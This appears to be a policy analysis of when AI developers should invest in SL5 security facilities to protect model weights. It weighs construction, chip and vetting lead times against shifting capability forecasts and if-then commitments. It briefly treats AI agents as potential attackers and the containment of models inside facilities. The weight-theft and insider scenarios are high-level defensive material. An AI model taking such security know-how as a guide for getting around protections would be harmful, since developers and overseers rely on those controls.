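The example also treats protection as all or nothing. A developer that waits will normally have some defences, and a finished facility will not stop every attack. L in the rule should therefore be the harm the facility would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm from a theft. If the facility would reduce the expected annual loss by only 75, the avoidable cost of waiting is 0.3 × (100 + 75) = 52.5.

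Finally, real forecasts improve gradually, and slower learning can make waiting much less attractive. Suppose that the year-1 news rules out the threat in only half of the cases where the model will never arrive, and that the developer builds in all the others. Waiting then costs 75 + 0.35 × 100 = 110, because the developer risks a year of exposure for news that prevents only half of the unnecessary builds.

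## How long secure facilities, hardware and vetting take

In the worked example, waiting was the cheapest plan if the facility took two years to build, and preparing in stages was the cheapest if it took three or four. A developer therefore needs to know its lead time to within about a year, and for most of SL5 it can't. The US government measures how long security clearances take, but for secure AI buildings and chips, developers have to rely on expert judgement. Estimates for SL5 as a whole range from about one year to about five.

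### Estimates for SL5 as a whole

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) give the longest estimate in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that defined the five levels. They thought the measures needed to stop the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and deploy, and advised starting soon. They gave five years as an example rather than working it out from a schedule, and the figure includes time to invent some of the technology as well as install it. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* reported it as the time that deployment could take, which makes it sound more like a firm installation estimate than it is.

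According to the same report, ordinary improvements take much less time. A developer that made them a priority could carry out most of the urgent recommendations within about a year. These include keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people use them and hiring outside experts to attack the system. These changes would close serious gaps but wouldn't stop a top-priority state operation.

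Part of the five-year estimate may already be out of date. RAND concluded in 2026 that proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models, so a developer that only wants to do that has less to invent. This conclusion doesn't shorten the estimate for a developer that wants to do research at SL5.

Two other figures are targets. Nevo's national sprint was meant to take two to three years from 2025. Thiergart said in 2025 that the SL5 Task Force aimed to have SL5 ready to deploy within three years, and the Task Force now gives the date as 2028 or 2029.

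The shortest estimate comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast during 2027. Dean estimated that a company with SL3 protection for its weights could reach SL5 in about 12 months if the government made it a top priority. Security professionals he polled at workshops also tended to expect that SL5 would need top-priority government help and take more than six months.

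| Source | Time to SL5 | Starting point | Effort assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues, 2024 | Perhaps five years | Developers' security in 2024 | Not specified |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years (target) | 2025 | National programme led by the White House |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | By 2028 or 2029 (target) | Preparation already under way | Cooperation across the industry |
| Dean, 2025 | About 12 months | SL3 already in place | Top-priority government effort |

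These estimates disagree less than they seem to. Dean starts from SL3, but he thought companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were still at SL2 in late 2024. RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months, so starting from SL2 would bring the total to 18 to 24 months on Dean's assumptions. His standard is also easier to meet. He counts weights as protected if the developer has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker who tries to steal them in under two months, whereas the operations that define SL5 can last for years.

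The estimates also count from different starting points. Five years from RAND's 2024 report is 2029, which fits the later of the Task Force's two dates, but only for a developer that began in 2024. A developer that begins in late 2026 and needs the full five years will finish in late 2031.

### Vetting, the best-measured part

The government's clearance times are a rough guide to private vetting, which involves similar interviews and checks. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that in mid-2026 defence contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. This included 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A Secret clearance, one level down, took an average of 197 days.

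Other official figures are lower, mostly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* shows an average of 205 days for a Top Secret clearance in the last quarter of 2025. The council oversees vetting across the federal government, so its figure also includes people who aren't contractors.

If the averages of 205 and 243 days described the same people, the slowest tenth would have waited about 585 days each. The averages come from different groups and quarters, so this figure is only illustrative, but it shows how much delay the older measure could leave out. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) found that many Top Secret candidates wait six months to a year, or longer. A developer whose chief hardware engineer has lived in four countries should plan for the slow end of the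 range.

All these figures are approximate. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not accurately recorded how long their clearances took. GAO also found a calculation error in the main investigating agency's statistics for spring 2024, and that nobody was measuring some of the time at the start of the process.

Vetting a whole team can take a developer much longer than vetting one person. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two top-tier people in a protected room at all times. Staffing one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, not allowing for holidays. Nine people could go through vetting together in about eight months. But if a developer needs 100 people and can start vetting only ten a month, the last group starts nine months after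 the first, and the whole programme takes about 17 months.

The developer can avoid waiting for everyone by vetting more people than it needs and opening the room when enough of them have passed. It can also let people start on less sensitive work before their vetting is complete, as the government does. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80 percent of federal workers who need vetting start before it is complete, based on their forms, fingerprints and the most informative checks. Only about half of the agencies supplied data for this estimate. The draft standard also allows provisional access if the developer adds other controls to make up for the missing checks.

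### Buildings and power

Nobody has measured how long it takes to build an SL5 data centre for AI research. In 2025, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The worked example drew on the average for an ordinary facility, which is about two years. That is probably close to the minimum for a new building that also needs shielding, controlled entrances and an isolated network.

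The two-to-three-year sprint looks tight by that measure. If construction alone takes two years, a three-year sprint leaves one year for the feasibility study and the pilots. Overlapping the stages would save time, but builders would start pouring foundations before the pilots had exposed the design's flaws.

The developer can't complete the design until it has decided what it is defending against. Thiergart and colleagues say that which of the government's construction rules it should follow depends on whether it fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. That decision costs almost nothing, but an argument about it could delay an expensive project for months.

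Accreditation might be quicker for a developer than for the government. A government agency has to approve a room before it can hold the most sensitive government secrets. Under the draft standard, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the room. This avoids a possible wait for an outside agency, but it also removes an independent check, because a company in a hurry to use an unfinished building would be asking one of its own employees for permission.

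Waiting for transformers and switchgear, the heavy equipment that brings power into a site and distributes it, can delay any data centre. A developer should count that wait as part of the lead time for security if SL5 forces it to move to a new site, but not if it would have built the data centre anyway.

### Chips

Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features "require years to develop" and that developers need to approach chip makers while they are still planning a chip's basic architecture. The chip maker then has to, in order, agree to the requirements, design the chip, send the design to be manufactured and deliver samples, which the developer tests before accepting the rest.

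The tests cover whether the host computer can read the chip's memory, whether the chip can prove its identity and settings, and whether it refuses code without a valid signature. A chip maker may be able to fix some failures with new firmware (the software built into the chip). Correcting a fault in the silicon requires another version of the chip, which may delay it by most of a design cycle.

Some of the research has already been done. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design cited in the draft standard, protects data on an AI chip without trusting the host's main processor. Because the design works, the remaining job is more like ordinary engineering, which is easier to schedule. But the design doesn't give the developer a chip that it can buy in the quantities it needs, or one that resists physical tampering.

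The chip schedule also makes the early end of the Task Force's target, the start of 2028, look difficult to meet. Even if a new feature took only two years from an agreed requirement to delivered chips, a developer that settled its requirements in October 2026 would receive the chips in October 2028. It could reach SL5 at the start of 2028 only if a chip maker had already designed the features in or the developer found a way to do without them.

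### Which part sets the finishing date

When several jobs run side by side, the longest chain of dependent tasks sets the finishing date. RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before paying for the next, because the cost rises steeply. But it says a developer that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to start the slowest measures from the higher levels at the same time as the easier ones.

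Suppose, with invented figures, that the building takes 36 months from first design to final approval and the chips take 42 months from first talks to installation. Vetting takes 14 months, with six to set up the system and eight to vet the first top-tier staff. Once all three are ready, the developer spends six months testing them together and moving its work across. The chips take longest, so it finishes after 42 + 6 = 48 months. The table shows what happens if one part of the plan changes.

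| Change to the plan | Finished after |
|---|---|
| None | 48 months |
| Building takes a year less | 48 months |
| Vetting takes twice as long | 48 months |
| Chips take a year less | 42 months |
| Building and chips both take a year less | 36 months |
| Chip designers need eight months of vetting first | 56 months |
| Developer misses a design and waits a year for the next | 60 months |
| Developer uses chips that already exist | 42 months |

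In this plan, paying heavily to finish construction a year earlier would not bring the facility into use any sooner, because the building would stand empty until the chips were ready. Shortening the chip schedule by a year would save only six months, because the building would then be the last part finished.

The developer could also wait 28 months before starting on vetting, and six before starting on the building, without finishing any later. Waiting on those jobs adds no exposure and keeps the option open, so the developer should use the time to improve its forecast. The case for starting immediately applies only to the chips, where the first step is to draw up requirements and hold meetings. If the developer already has a suitable chip, it should start on the building immediately instead.

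The three chains partly depend on one another, though. The draft standard's access tiers also cover outside engineers who develop critical components, so chip designers may need vetting before they can begin. That would add a background check to the start of the slowest chain. Once a protected room is in use, even a supplier repairing a rack needs a top-tier escort throughout the visit. If a developer has two or three top-tier staff, its engineers could spend much of their time waiting for an escort.

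One part of the draft standard, screening incoming data for sabotage, can't be given a duration because nobody knows when research will make it reliable. RAND tried to avoid this problem by leaving solutions that needed novel research out of its own list of SL5 measures. A developer can estimate at least roughly when it will finish everything on RAND's list. If it also requires reliable screening before it calls itself SL5, it can't set a finishing date, even if it spends more on hardware or buildings.

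### What money and urgency can speed up

Security work can move quickly when it only requires reassigning existing staff, which a company can do in weeks. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Reassigned engineers can reduce access to model weights, remove stray copies and repair software. RAND's one-year recommendations include some form of all three.

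Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre is another fairly quick improvement. In Dean's example of a weight theft, about two terabytes leave in a month, which requires a steady connection of only about six megabits per second, slower than many home broadband lines. Capping total outflow at a tenth of that rate would stretch the same theft to at least ten months. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A software limit is quick to introduce but easier for a skilled intruder to remove than a hardware one.

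AI should help most with software, including reviewing codebases, which Nevo noted can run to billions of lines at leading AI companies. In the invented plan above, however, faster software work shortens only the final six months of testing. It doesn't shorten the 42 months before them unless the developer is waiting for software.

There is good evidence that governments can speed up background checks. Leaving out the slowest tenth, the average investigation for high-risk jobs, including those that need a Top Secret clearance, fell from 157 days to 60 under recent reforms. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* recorded an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases in early 2026, when investigations were at their fastest in over a decade.

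The whole vetting process has sped up less than the investigations have. For contractors, the decision after the investigation now takes longer than the investigation itself, although the council still describes the investigation as the longest phase. Halving the 97-day investigation would cut the 243-day total by only a fifth, to about 195 days. The faster investigations may not last, because pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. A surge of applicants from AI companies would add to this backlog if they used the same investigators.

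Rushing more people through vetting makes a programme quicker but probably less safe, because the checks may be less thorough. The Manhattan Project, the obvious precedent for a crash programme, built secret factories and whole towns in about three years during the Second World War, but it had spies on its staff. Dean assumed that about 0.5 percent of people with privileged access at a leading US developer would be leaking to a rival state, roughly the rate he gives for the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one spy would be about 63 percent in a group of 200 and 39 percent in a group of 100. Needing fewer trusted people therefore makes the programme safer as well as quicker.

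Money and political priority can speed up construction, since a builder can add shifts and crews and a government can move a project to the front of the queue for permits and equipment. Building faster costs more in wages, and a developer that starts before the design is settled will also have to redo some of the work. Rework is harder in a secure building than in an ordinary one, because cutting into a continuous shield means testing the whole enclosure again.

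Dean also thought location would affect the speed. In his scenario, China reaches SL5 a few months before the United States, partly because its AI work has moved to a single large zone while American data centres are scattered. A developer that concentrates its sensitive work on one site has fewer buildings to finish and fewer people to vet.

Chip schedules are the hardest to shorten. A developer can pay a chip maker to assign more engineers or to put its order first, but design still has to come before manufacture, and manufacture before testing. Government agencies could save chip makers some time by releasing their own tamper protection, as Nevo proposed.

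Avoiding the need for a new chip saves the most time. If the developer can use existing chips by running only programs it has checked for leaks, it finishes the hypothetical plan six months sooner, and 18 months sooner than a developer that has just missed the cutoff for a chip design. Only the protected rooms would then prevent intruders from physically reaching the hardware.

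## What waiting reveals about AI capabilities

A developer that waits gives up slack in exchange for a better forecast, which helps only if it could change the decision to build. Suppose the developer estimates a 60 percent chance of needing a secure facility and should build at anything above 40 percent, the break-even point in the basic worked example. If news could only move the estimate to 50 or 70 percent, the developer should build either way and gains nothing by waiting. News that could lower the estimate to 20 percent may be worth waiting for, because the developer would then avoid the expense of building.

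The news also has to arrive in time. If the facility takes three years to build and the developer will need it in four, the developer can wait 12 months for an answer without harm. If the answer takes 18 months, the developer will go six months without the protection it needs, however clear the answer is.

### Forecasts that moved out and back in

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, publishes revisions to its forecasts, which show what one group of forecasters learned by waiting. It forecasts when several milestones will arrive. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research. Its arrival is close to the moment the SL5 Task Force is preparing for. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think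 a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived.

When the group published its scenario in April 2025, the authors' own medians were later than 2027. The AI Futures Project later gave one author's as 2028 and another's as the early 2030s. Since then it has revised its dates in both directions:

| When | Revision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did | Later |
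| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo moves his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Earlier |
| Summer 2026 | Small changes, with three forecasting methods in close agreement | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Eli Lifland moves his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 | Earlier |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay in the December revision to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, evidence of that speed-up brought the dates forward again. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3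 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 percent.

Some of the shift in forecast timelines came from a change in how AI capabilities are measured. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a switch to a new version of METR's tests first among its reasons for the April revision.

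A good forecaster's revisions can change direction, because a forecaster who knew which way the next revision would go should make it immediately. The size of the revisions also shows that waiting brings new information, which is what gives an option its value. But the information came too late for any developer with a long build ahead. At the start of 2026, a developer that planned around Kokotajlo's median of late 2029 and needed three years to build had until late 2026 to start. In April the median moved to mid-2028, which meant the developer should have started in mid-2025.

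Waiting may not narrow the range of plausible dates either. When a reader asked whether a year of data from 2026 would reduce the uncertainty about automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "but also it could easily go up". Forecasters will probably become more confident if the milestone seems closer, but if it seems further away, the possible dates spread over more years, partly because computing power and research staff are likely to grow more slowly later on. So a developer that waits is most likely to get a clear forecast if that forecast leaves it little time.

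Even in the summer of 2026, when the group felt somewhat more confident, one of its three forecasters put the chance of an Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 at 60 percent, and by January 2035 at 80 percent. A developer relying on his forecast would have had to plan both for needing its facility within four years and for still not needing it after eight.

Other observers drew different conclusions from the evidence of November 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued that internal data from OpenAI and Google showed AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the best-known forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts had projected. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable detail, whereas METR studied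 only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied. Thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far under 50 percent. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than that or had no fallback for a later arrival.

### How precisely anyone can measure progress

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months.

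In January, METR (2026) more than doubled its number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, to measure the best models more precisely. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and they were running out of them. METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 was five to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

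These errors matter less for a decision about timing than their size suggests. If the horizon doubles every four months, an estimate of twice the true horizon puts the model only four months ahead of its true position. METR (2026) suspected that errors in its task lengths had inflated the horizons of the best models. Correcting for them might cut those horizons by about 30 percent, or two months of progress, and METR couldn't rule out a cut of 60 percent, or about five months. The whole range for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in a November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

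A much bigger problem is that nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous. Lifland's estimate for an Automated Coder was about 125 years of human work. A commenter on the group's site thought that one month, at 80 percent reliability, might be enough. If the horizon doubles every four months, growing from one month to 125 years would take about three and a half years. The group expects the trend to steepen, which would shorten that gap. Another year of measurements would extend the trend, but it might do little to show which horizon is dangerous.

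The harder tests METR released in November 2026 include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. This weakness affects when AI could take over research, because researchers have to judge which questions are worth pursuing. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these abilities as getting harder to measure.

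Much of the best evidence is also private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate, based on benchmark scores, that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it included models the company had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

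A developer learns what its own models can do before anyone else does. It needs help from chip makers and government agencies years in advance, but they have to decide with less evidence, so a developer that waits until it is convinced may still have to wait for them.

### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's grades for its models' dangerous abilities also provide one direct measure of warning time. The top two grades are High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a launched model as High in cyber capability in February 2026 and named its first Critical model about seven months later, in September. According to the company's framework, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, a model can qualify as Critical if it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

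If a developer had waited for the High rating to start building a facility that takes three years to complete, the facility would have been ready almost two and a half years after the Critical rating. If the facility had already been built, the seven months between the two ratings would have been just enough time to activate it on the SL5 Task Force's six-month target, but far too little if activation took 18 months.

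This is one developer's scale in one domain, and the developer itself decides when a model has reached each grade. The interval could be much longer for other abilities. A model also may not need SL5 on the day it becomes Critical in cyber capability. A personal blog, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that OpenAI rated a model High in AI self-improvement in November 2026, so there may soon be a second case to compare.

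### Tying the decision to an evaluation

Instead of relying on a forecast, a developer can make an if-then commitment to raise its security to a stated level if an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a stated threshold. In options terms, this is a rule for exercising the option, written before there is pressure to ignore it.

METR helped to devise these commitments. Its policy director argued in a talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), that they let people who disagree about the pace of AI agree on a policy. Somebody who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away has no reason to object, because the developer never has to act if that forecast is right and has already worked out its response if it is wrong.

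Painter had also seen the commitments change how companies act in the present. Managers tend to see model development as the core business and security as nice to have. Once they have promised to halt development until the required security is in place (a promise that at least one developer has since loosened), they see that security may one day determine how fast they can develop models, and they hire more people for it. So even before any threshold is crossed, the commitment can shorten the remaining lead time.

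AI Lab Watch points out that a company that reaches a capability threshold won't necessarily have the matching security, or be able to turn it on. Painter described a developer with fewer than 30 staff that might have to stop all its research and put everybody to work on security. A company like that would only start building the security it needs once it reached the threshold.

An if-then commitment also depends on someone being able to show that a model has not crossed the threshold. Developers have mostly done this with what Painter called an inability argument, in which testers give the model harder and harder tasks until it fails. Painter thought such arguments were becoming harder to make for almost every kind of danger. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that would take an expert eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as the experts had in their first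 two hours. Companies also tended to publish evaluations that explored generally what a model could do, without showing that they had found its limits.

He suggested that developers might have to use other triggers, such as incident reports or how heavily their own researchers rely on the model. These are closer to real work than tests are, but they can be just as hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't translate into equal gains for the whole company. It estimated that the overall speed-up was about twofold.

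Observers can still disagree about whether AI has reached a given capability, as they have over Anthropic's commitment on AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR's estimate for October was almost exactly at the threshold, but the range, 1.3 to 3 years of progress in one, extends well to either side. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from one of Anthropic's founders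 promising a report on where the company stood.

Some triggers are slow by design. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This delay reduces the risk of a false alarm, but it leaves the developer less time to improve its security.

### Moving the trigger earlier

If a protection takes three years to prepare, the developer has to set its trigger at the capability expected three years before models reach the dangerous level. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs SL5 once its time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or about a year of human work, and that time horizons double every four months. Three years is nine doublings, so the trigger has to be 2,000 hours divided by 2⁹, or about four hours.

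An early trigger produces more false alarms, because progress has more time to stall before the model becomes dangerous. If there is a 15 percent chance each year that it stalls for good, the figures are as follows:

| Time needed after the trigger | Horizon at which to act | Chance that the protection is never needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 700 hours | 8% |
| 18 months | about 90 hours | 22% |
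| 3 years | about 4 hours | 39% |

On Lee's figures, models passed four hours between August 2025 and February 2026. A developer that followed this rule would have started building by the beginning of 2026, with only a 61 percent chance of ever needing the facility. That can still be the right decision, because the break-even point is 40 percent.

A late trigger has fewer false alarms but is harder to measure. Both 90 and 700 hours are far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's earlier tests became unreliable. METR's longer tasks may help, but someone has to keep developing harder ones before models can complete the existing ones.

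An early trigger is also more sensitive to errors in the trend. The facility would be ready 18 months before the developer needed it if the horizon doubled every six months instead of every four, and 18 months late if it doubled every two. METR's findings about Anthropic make the faster case plausible.

A developer that prepares in stages doesn't have to choose a single trigger. It can act on an early, unreliable sign when the next step is cheap, such as agreeing chip requirements or choosing a site, and require stronger evidence before paying for construction. In the worked example, even when splitting the work raised the total cost, preparing in stages was best at probabilities between about 10 and 89 percent, so an alarm that is right 61 percent of the time would justify starting the first stage.

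The latest possible trigger is a theft. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company moves to the fourth level of protection for its weights only after China has stolen its best model. Waiting for a theft avoids false alarms about whether a state will attack, but the added security can protect only later models.

### What a developer learns only by building

Some important uncertainties remain however long a developer waits. Better capability forecasts can't show how much slower research is on an isolated network, how many good researchers would leave rather than go through vetting, or whether activation takes six months or 18. To find out, the developer has to build something and have people work in it.

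Suppose a facility costs 100, and there is a 50 percent chance that research inside it would be so slow that the developer would never activate it. Building without finding out wastes 50 on average. If the developer would otherwise be certain to build, a pilot that costs 10 and settles the question is well worth buying. If it would build only with probability q, the pilot saves 50q on average, so it is worth buying when q is above 20 percent. The developer could delay the pilot until an alarm makes construction likely, but the pilot would then add to the lead time.

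The SL5 Task Force's planned prototype data centre would be a pilot of this kind. Its results could go out of date because research methods are changing. METR heard at Anthropic that most research now advances with AI assistance. Researchers might lose much less by giving up outside tools if their best model ran on the isolated network, and much more if it didn't. The pilot would therefore have to include the model they rely on.

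A developer that builds early can also miss what it would have learned by waiting. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that it was unclear where AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, belonged on RAND's scale of attackers. It judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against these agents and so doubted that either deserved an SL3 rating, although the weights alone might be better protected. A developer that had settled its whole design in 2024, with foreign hackers in mind, might now have to change how the facility contains the models inside it. It would have lost much less if it had built only a pilot by then.

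## What can be recovered if the decision was wrong

A developer that builds a secure facility it never needs can still use or sell part of it. If the developer waits instead and a foreign state steals its best model, it can't get the copy back, although the copy will matter less once other companies have models as good. To compare the two mistakes, the developer has to estimate how much of each loss is permanent.

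### What an unneeded facility is still good for

The parts of a secure facility differ greatly in how well they keep their value:

| Part | Use if the threat never arrives | What reduces its value |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Site for an ordinary data centre | A fall in demand for computing |
| Power supply | Any large user of electricity | A fall in demand for computing |
| Shielding | Very little outside secret government work | New racks that don't fit the enclosures |
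| AI chips | Training or running any model | The next generation of chips |
| Vetting records | Guarding against insiders at lower levels | Staff leaving, checks expiring |

Land and power are the safest purchases because an ordinary data centre needs both. A secure site may also need open ground around the building, but the developer can build on that ground later or sell it.

A developer that turned out not to need shielding would recover almost none of its cost, because a wall that blocks radio signals is worth nothing to a company that isn't worried about spies. A defence contractor might want such rooms, but under the draft SL5 standard the developer's own security chief approves them, so a government agency would have to inspect them before they could be used for secrets. The walls should outlast several generations of chips, but the shielded rack enclosures may not, because the next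 generation of equipment may be larger or run hotter.

AI chips lose value fastest, but they do so whether or not anyone tries to steal a model. The developer can avoid most of the waste by using them for ordinary work until activation. But Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of hardware and tests for tampering and counterfeit parts, and a chip that has spent two years in an ordinary data centre would probably have to go through these checks again before it could hold protected weights.

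Top-tier vetting expires after 13 months, but the procedures behind it last longer. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations usually choose. They also plan to show how SL5 relates to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. A developer that did this work but never activated SL5 might still find it easier to sell to the government.

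Some of the spending also protects against weaker attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels for protecting research know-how, each of which includes the measures in the levels below it. They treat compartmentalisation as the central principle throughout. A developer that compartmentalises its secrets to guard against a foreign state also limits what a disgruntled employee can take. It gets much less everyday benefit from isolated buildings and travel restrictions.

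The developer can reduce the possible waste by keeping the specialised part small. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, and the strictest rules would affect only small groups. But the draft standard puts every machine on the isolated network, including those researchers use for experiments, inside a protected room.

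### When the resale value disappears

A high reusable share can make a security investment look less risky than it is. Suppose an ordinary data centre costs 900, a secure one of the same size costs 1,000, and only 10 of the extra 100 has any ordinary use. If the threat never arrives, the developer can reuse 91 percent of the facility but only 10 percent of what it spent on security. Both percentages describe the same loss of 90, which is the amount that matters in choosing between building now and waiting.

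Using the building as an ordinary data centre recovers value only if the developer needs one, and that depends on why the threat never arrived. If somebody invents a cheaper defence, demand for AI may still be strong, and the developer can fill the building with ordinary work. If AI progress stalls, the developer may already have too much computing capacity, and so may everyone who could buy the building. Pindyck makes the same point about a steel plant, which is worth little to other steel companies when the steel market is weak.

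The reason a facility turns out to be unnecessary can change the decision, because it affects how much the developer can recover. In the basic worked example, the facility cost 100, waiting cost 75, and there was a 70 percent chance that the developer would never need the facility. Suppose the developer could recover 80 if someone invented a cheaper defence but only 20 if AI progress stalled. If a cheaper defence were the only reason it might not need the facility, building now would cost 100 − 0.7 × 80 = 44, which is less than waiting. If a stall were the only reason, building now would cost 86, which is more than waiting. So a developer that mainly doubts whether AI will keep improving should be slower to build than one that mainly doubts whether it will need this particular defence.

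### Designing protection in and adding it later

Some protections are easy to add to a finished building, such as encryption devices on the links between sites. The draft standard requires two in a row on each link, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. A developer can't add tamper protection to a finished chip, so getting it later means paying for a new chip. Shielding falls in between, and the cost of adding it later depends heavily on whether the original builders left room for it.

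Suppose, with invented figures, that shielding a hall during construction costs 20. Adding the shielding to an ordinary hall later costs 60 and closes the hall for three months, which costs another 25 in lost work. The builders can instead spend 5 to prepare the hall for shielding by leaving space, strengthening the floor and routing pipes so that few cross the future shield. The developer can add the shielding later for 25 without closing the hall.

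| Plan | Cost now | Further cost if it needs shielding | Expected cost at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield during construction | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Prepare the hall and shield it later | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Build an ordinary hall and convert it later | 0 | 85 | 25.5 |

On these figures, preparing the hall is cheapest if the chance of needing the shielding is between about 8 and 60 percent. Even a developer that thinks SL5 unlikely could therefore have good reason to make its new buildings easy to convert. It must still allow for the time a conversion takes, though, and preparing new halls doesn't reduce the cost of converting older ones.

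### Why a developer with an old data centre waits longer

Only the remaining cost and lead time should affect what a developer does next, as with the part-built facility in the worked example. But a developer that already owns an unprotected data centre can have good reason to wait longer than one that owns nothing.

Suppose two developers have the same beliefs about the threat. One is about to build a data centre and can make it secure for an extra 100. The other finished an ordinary data centre last year. A secure replacement would cost it 1,000, and it could recover 600 by selling the old site and moving the chips, so switching would cost a net 400. If the protection would prevent 250 of expected harm, the first developer should build a secure data centre and the second should keep its existing one.

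Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, gave the standard account of this behaviour. A firm outside a market has an option to enter, and a firm inside has an option to leave. Each gives up its option by using it, so both hesitate. A firm therefore enters at a price well above the price at which it leaves.

In Al-Foraih and colleagues' example of a plant with volatility of 10 percent and instant construction, a firm should open the plant when the price is about 24 percent above the running cost, and Dixit's approach gives a closing price about 17 percent below it. Between those prices, a firm neither enters nor leaves the market. If the price never changed, the gap between the opening and closing prices would be only 2.5 percent of the running cost.

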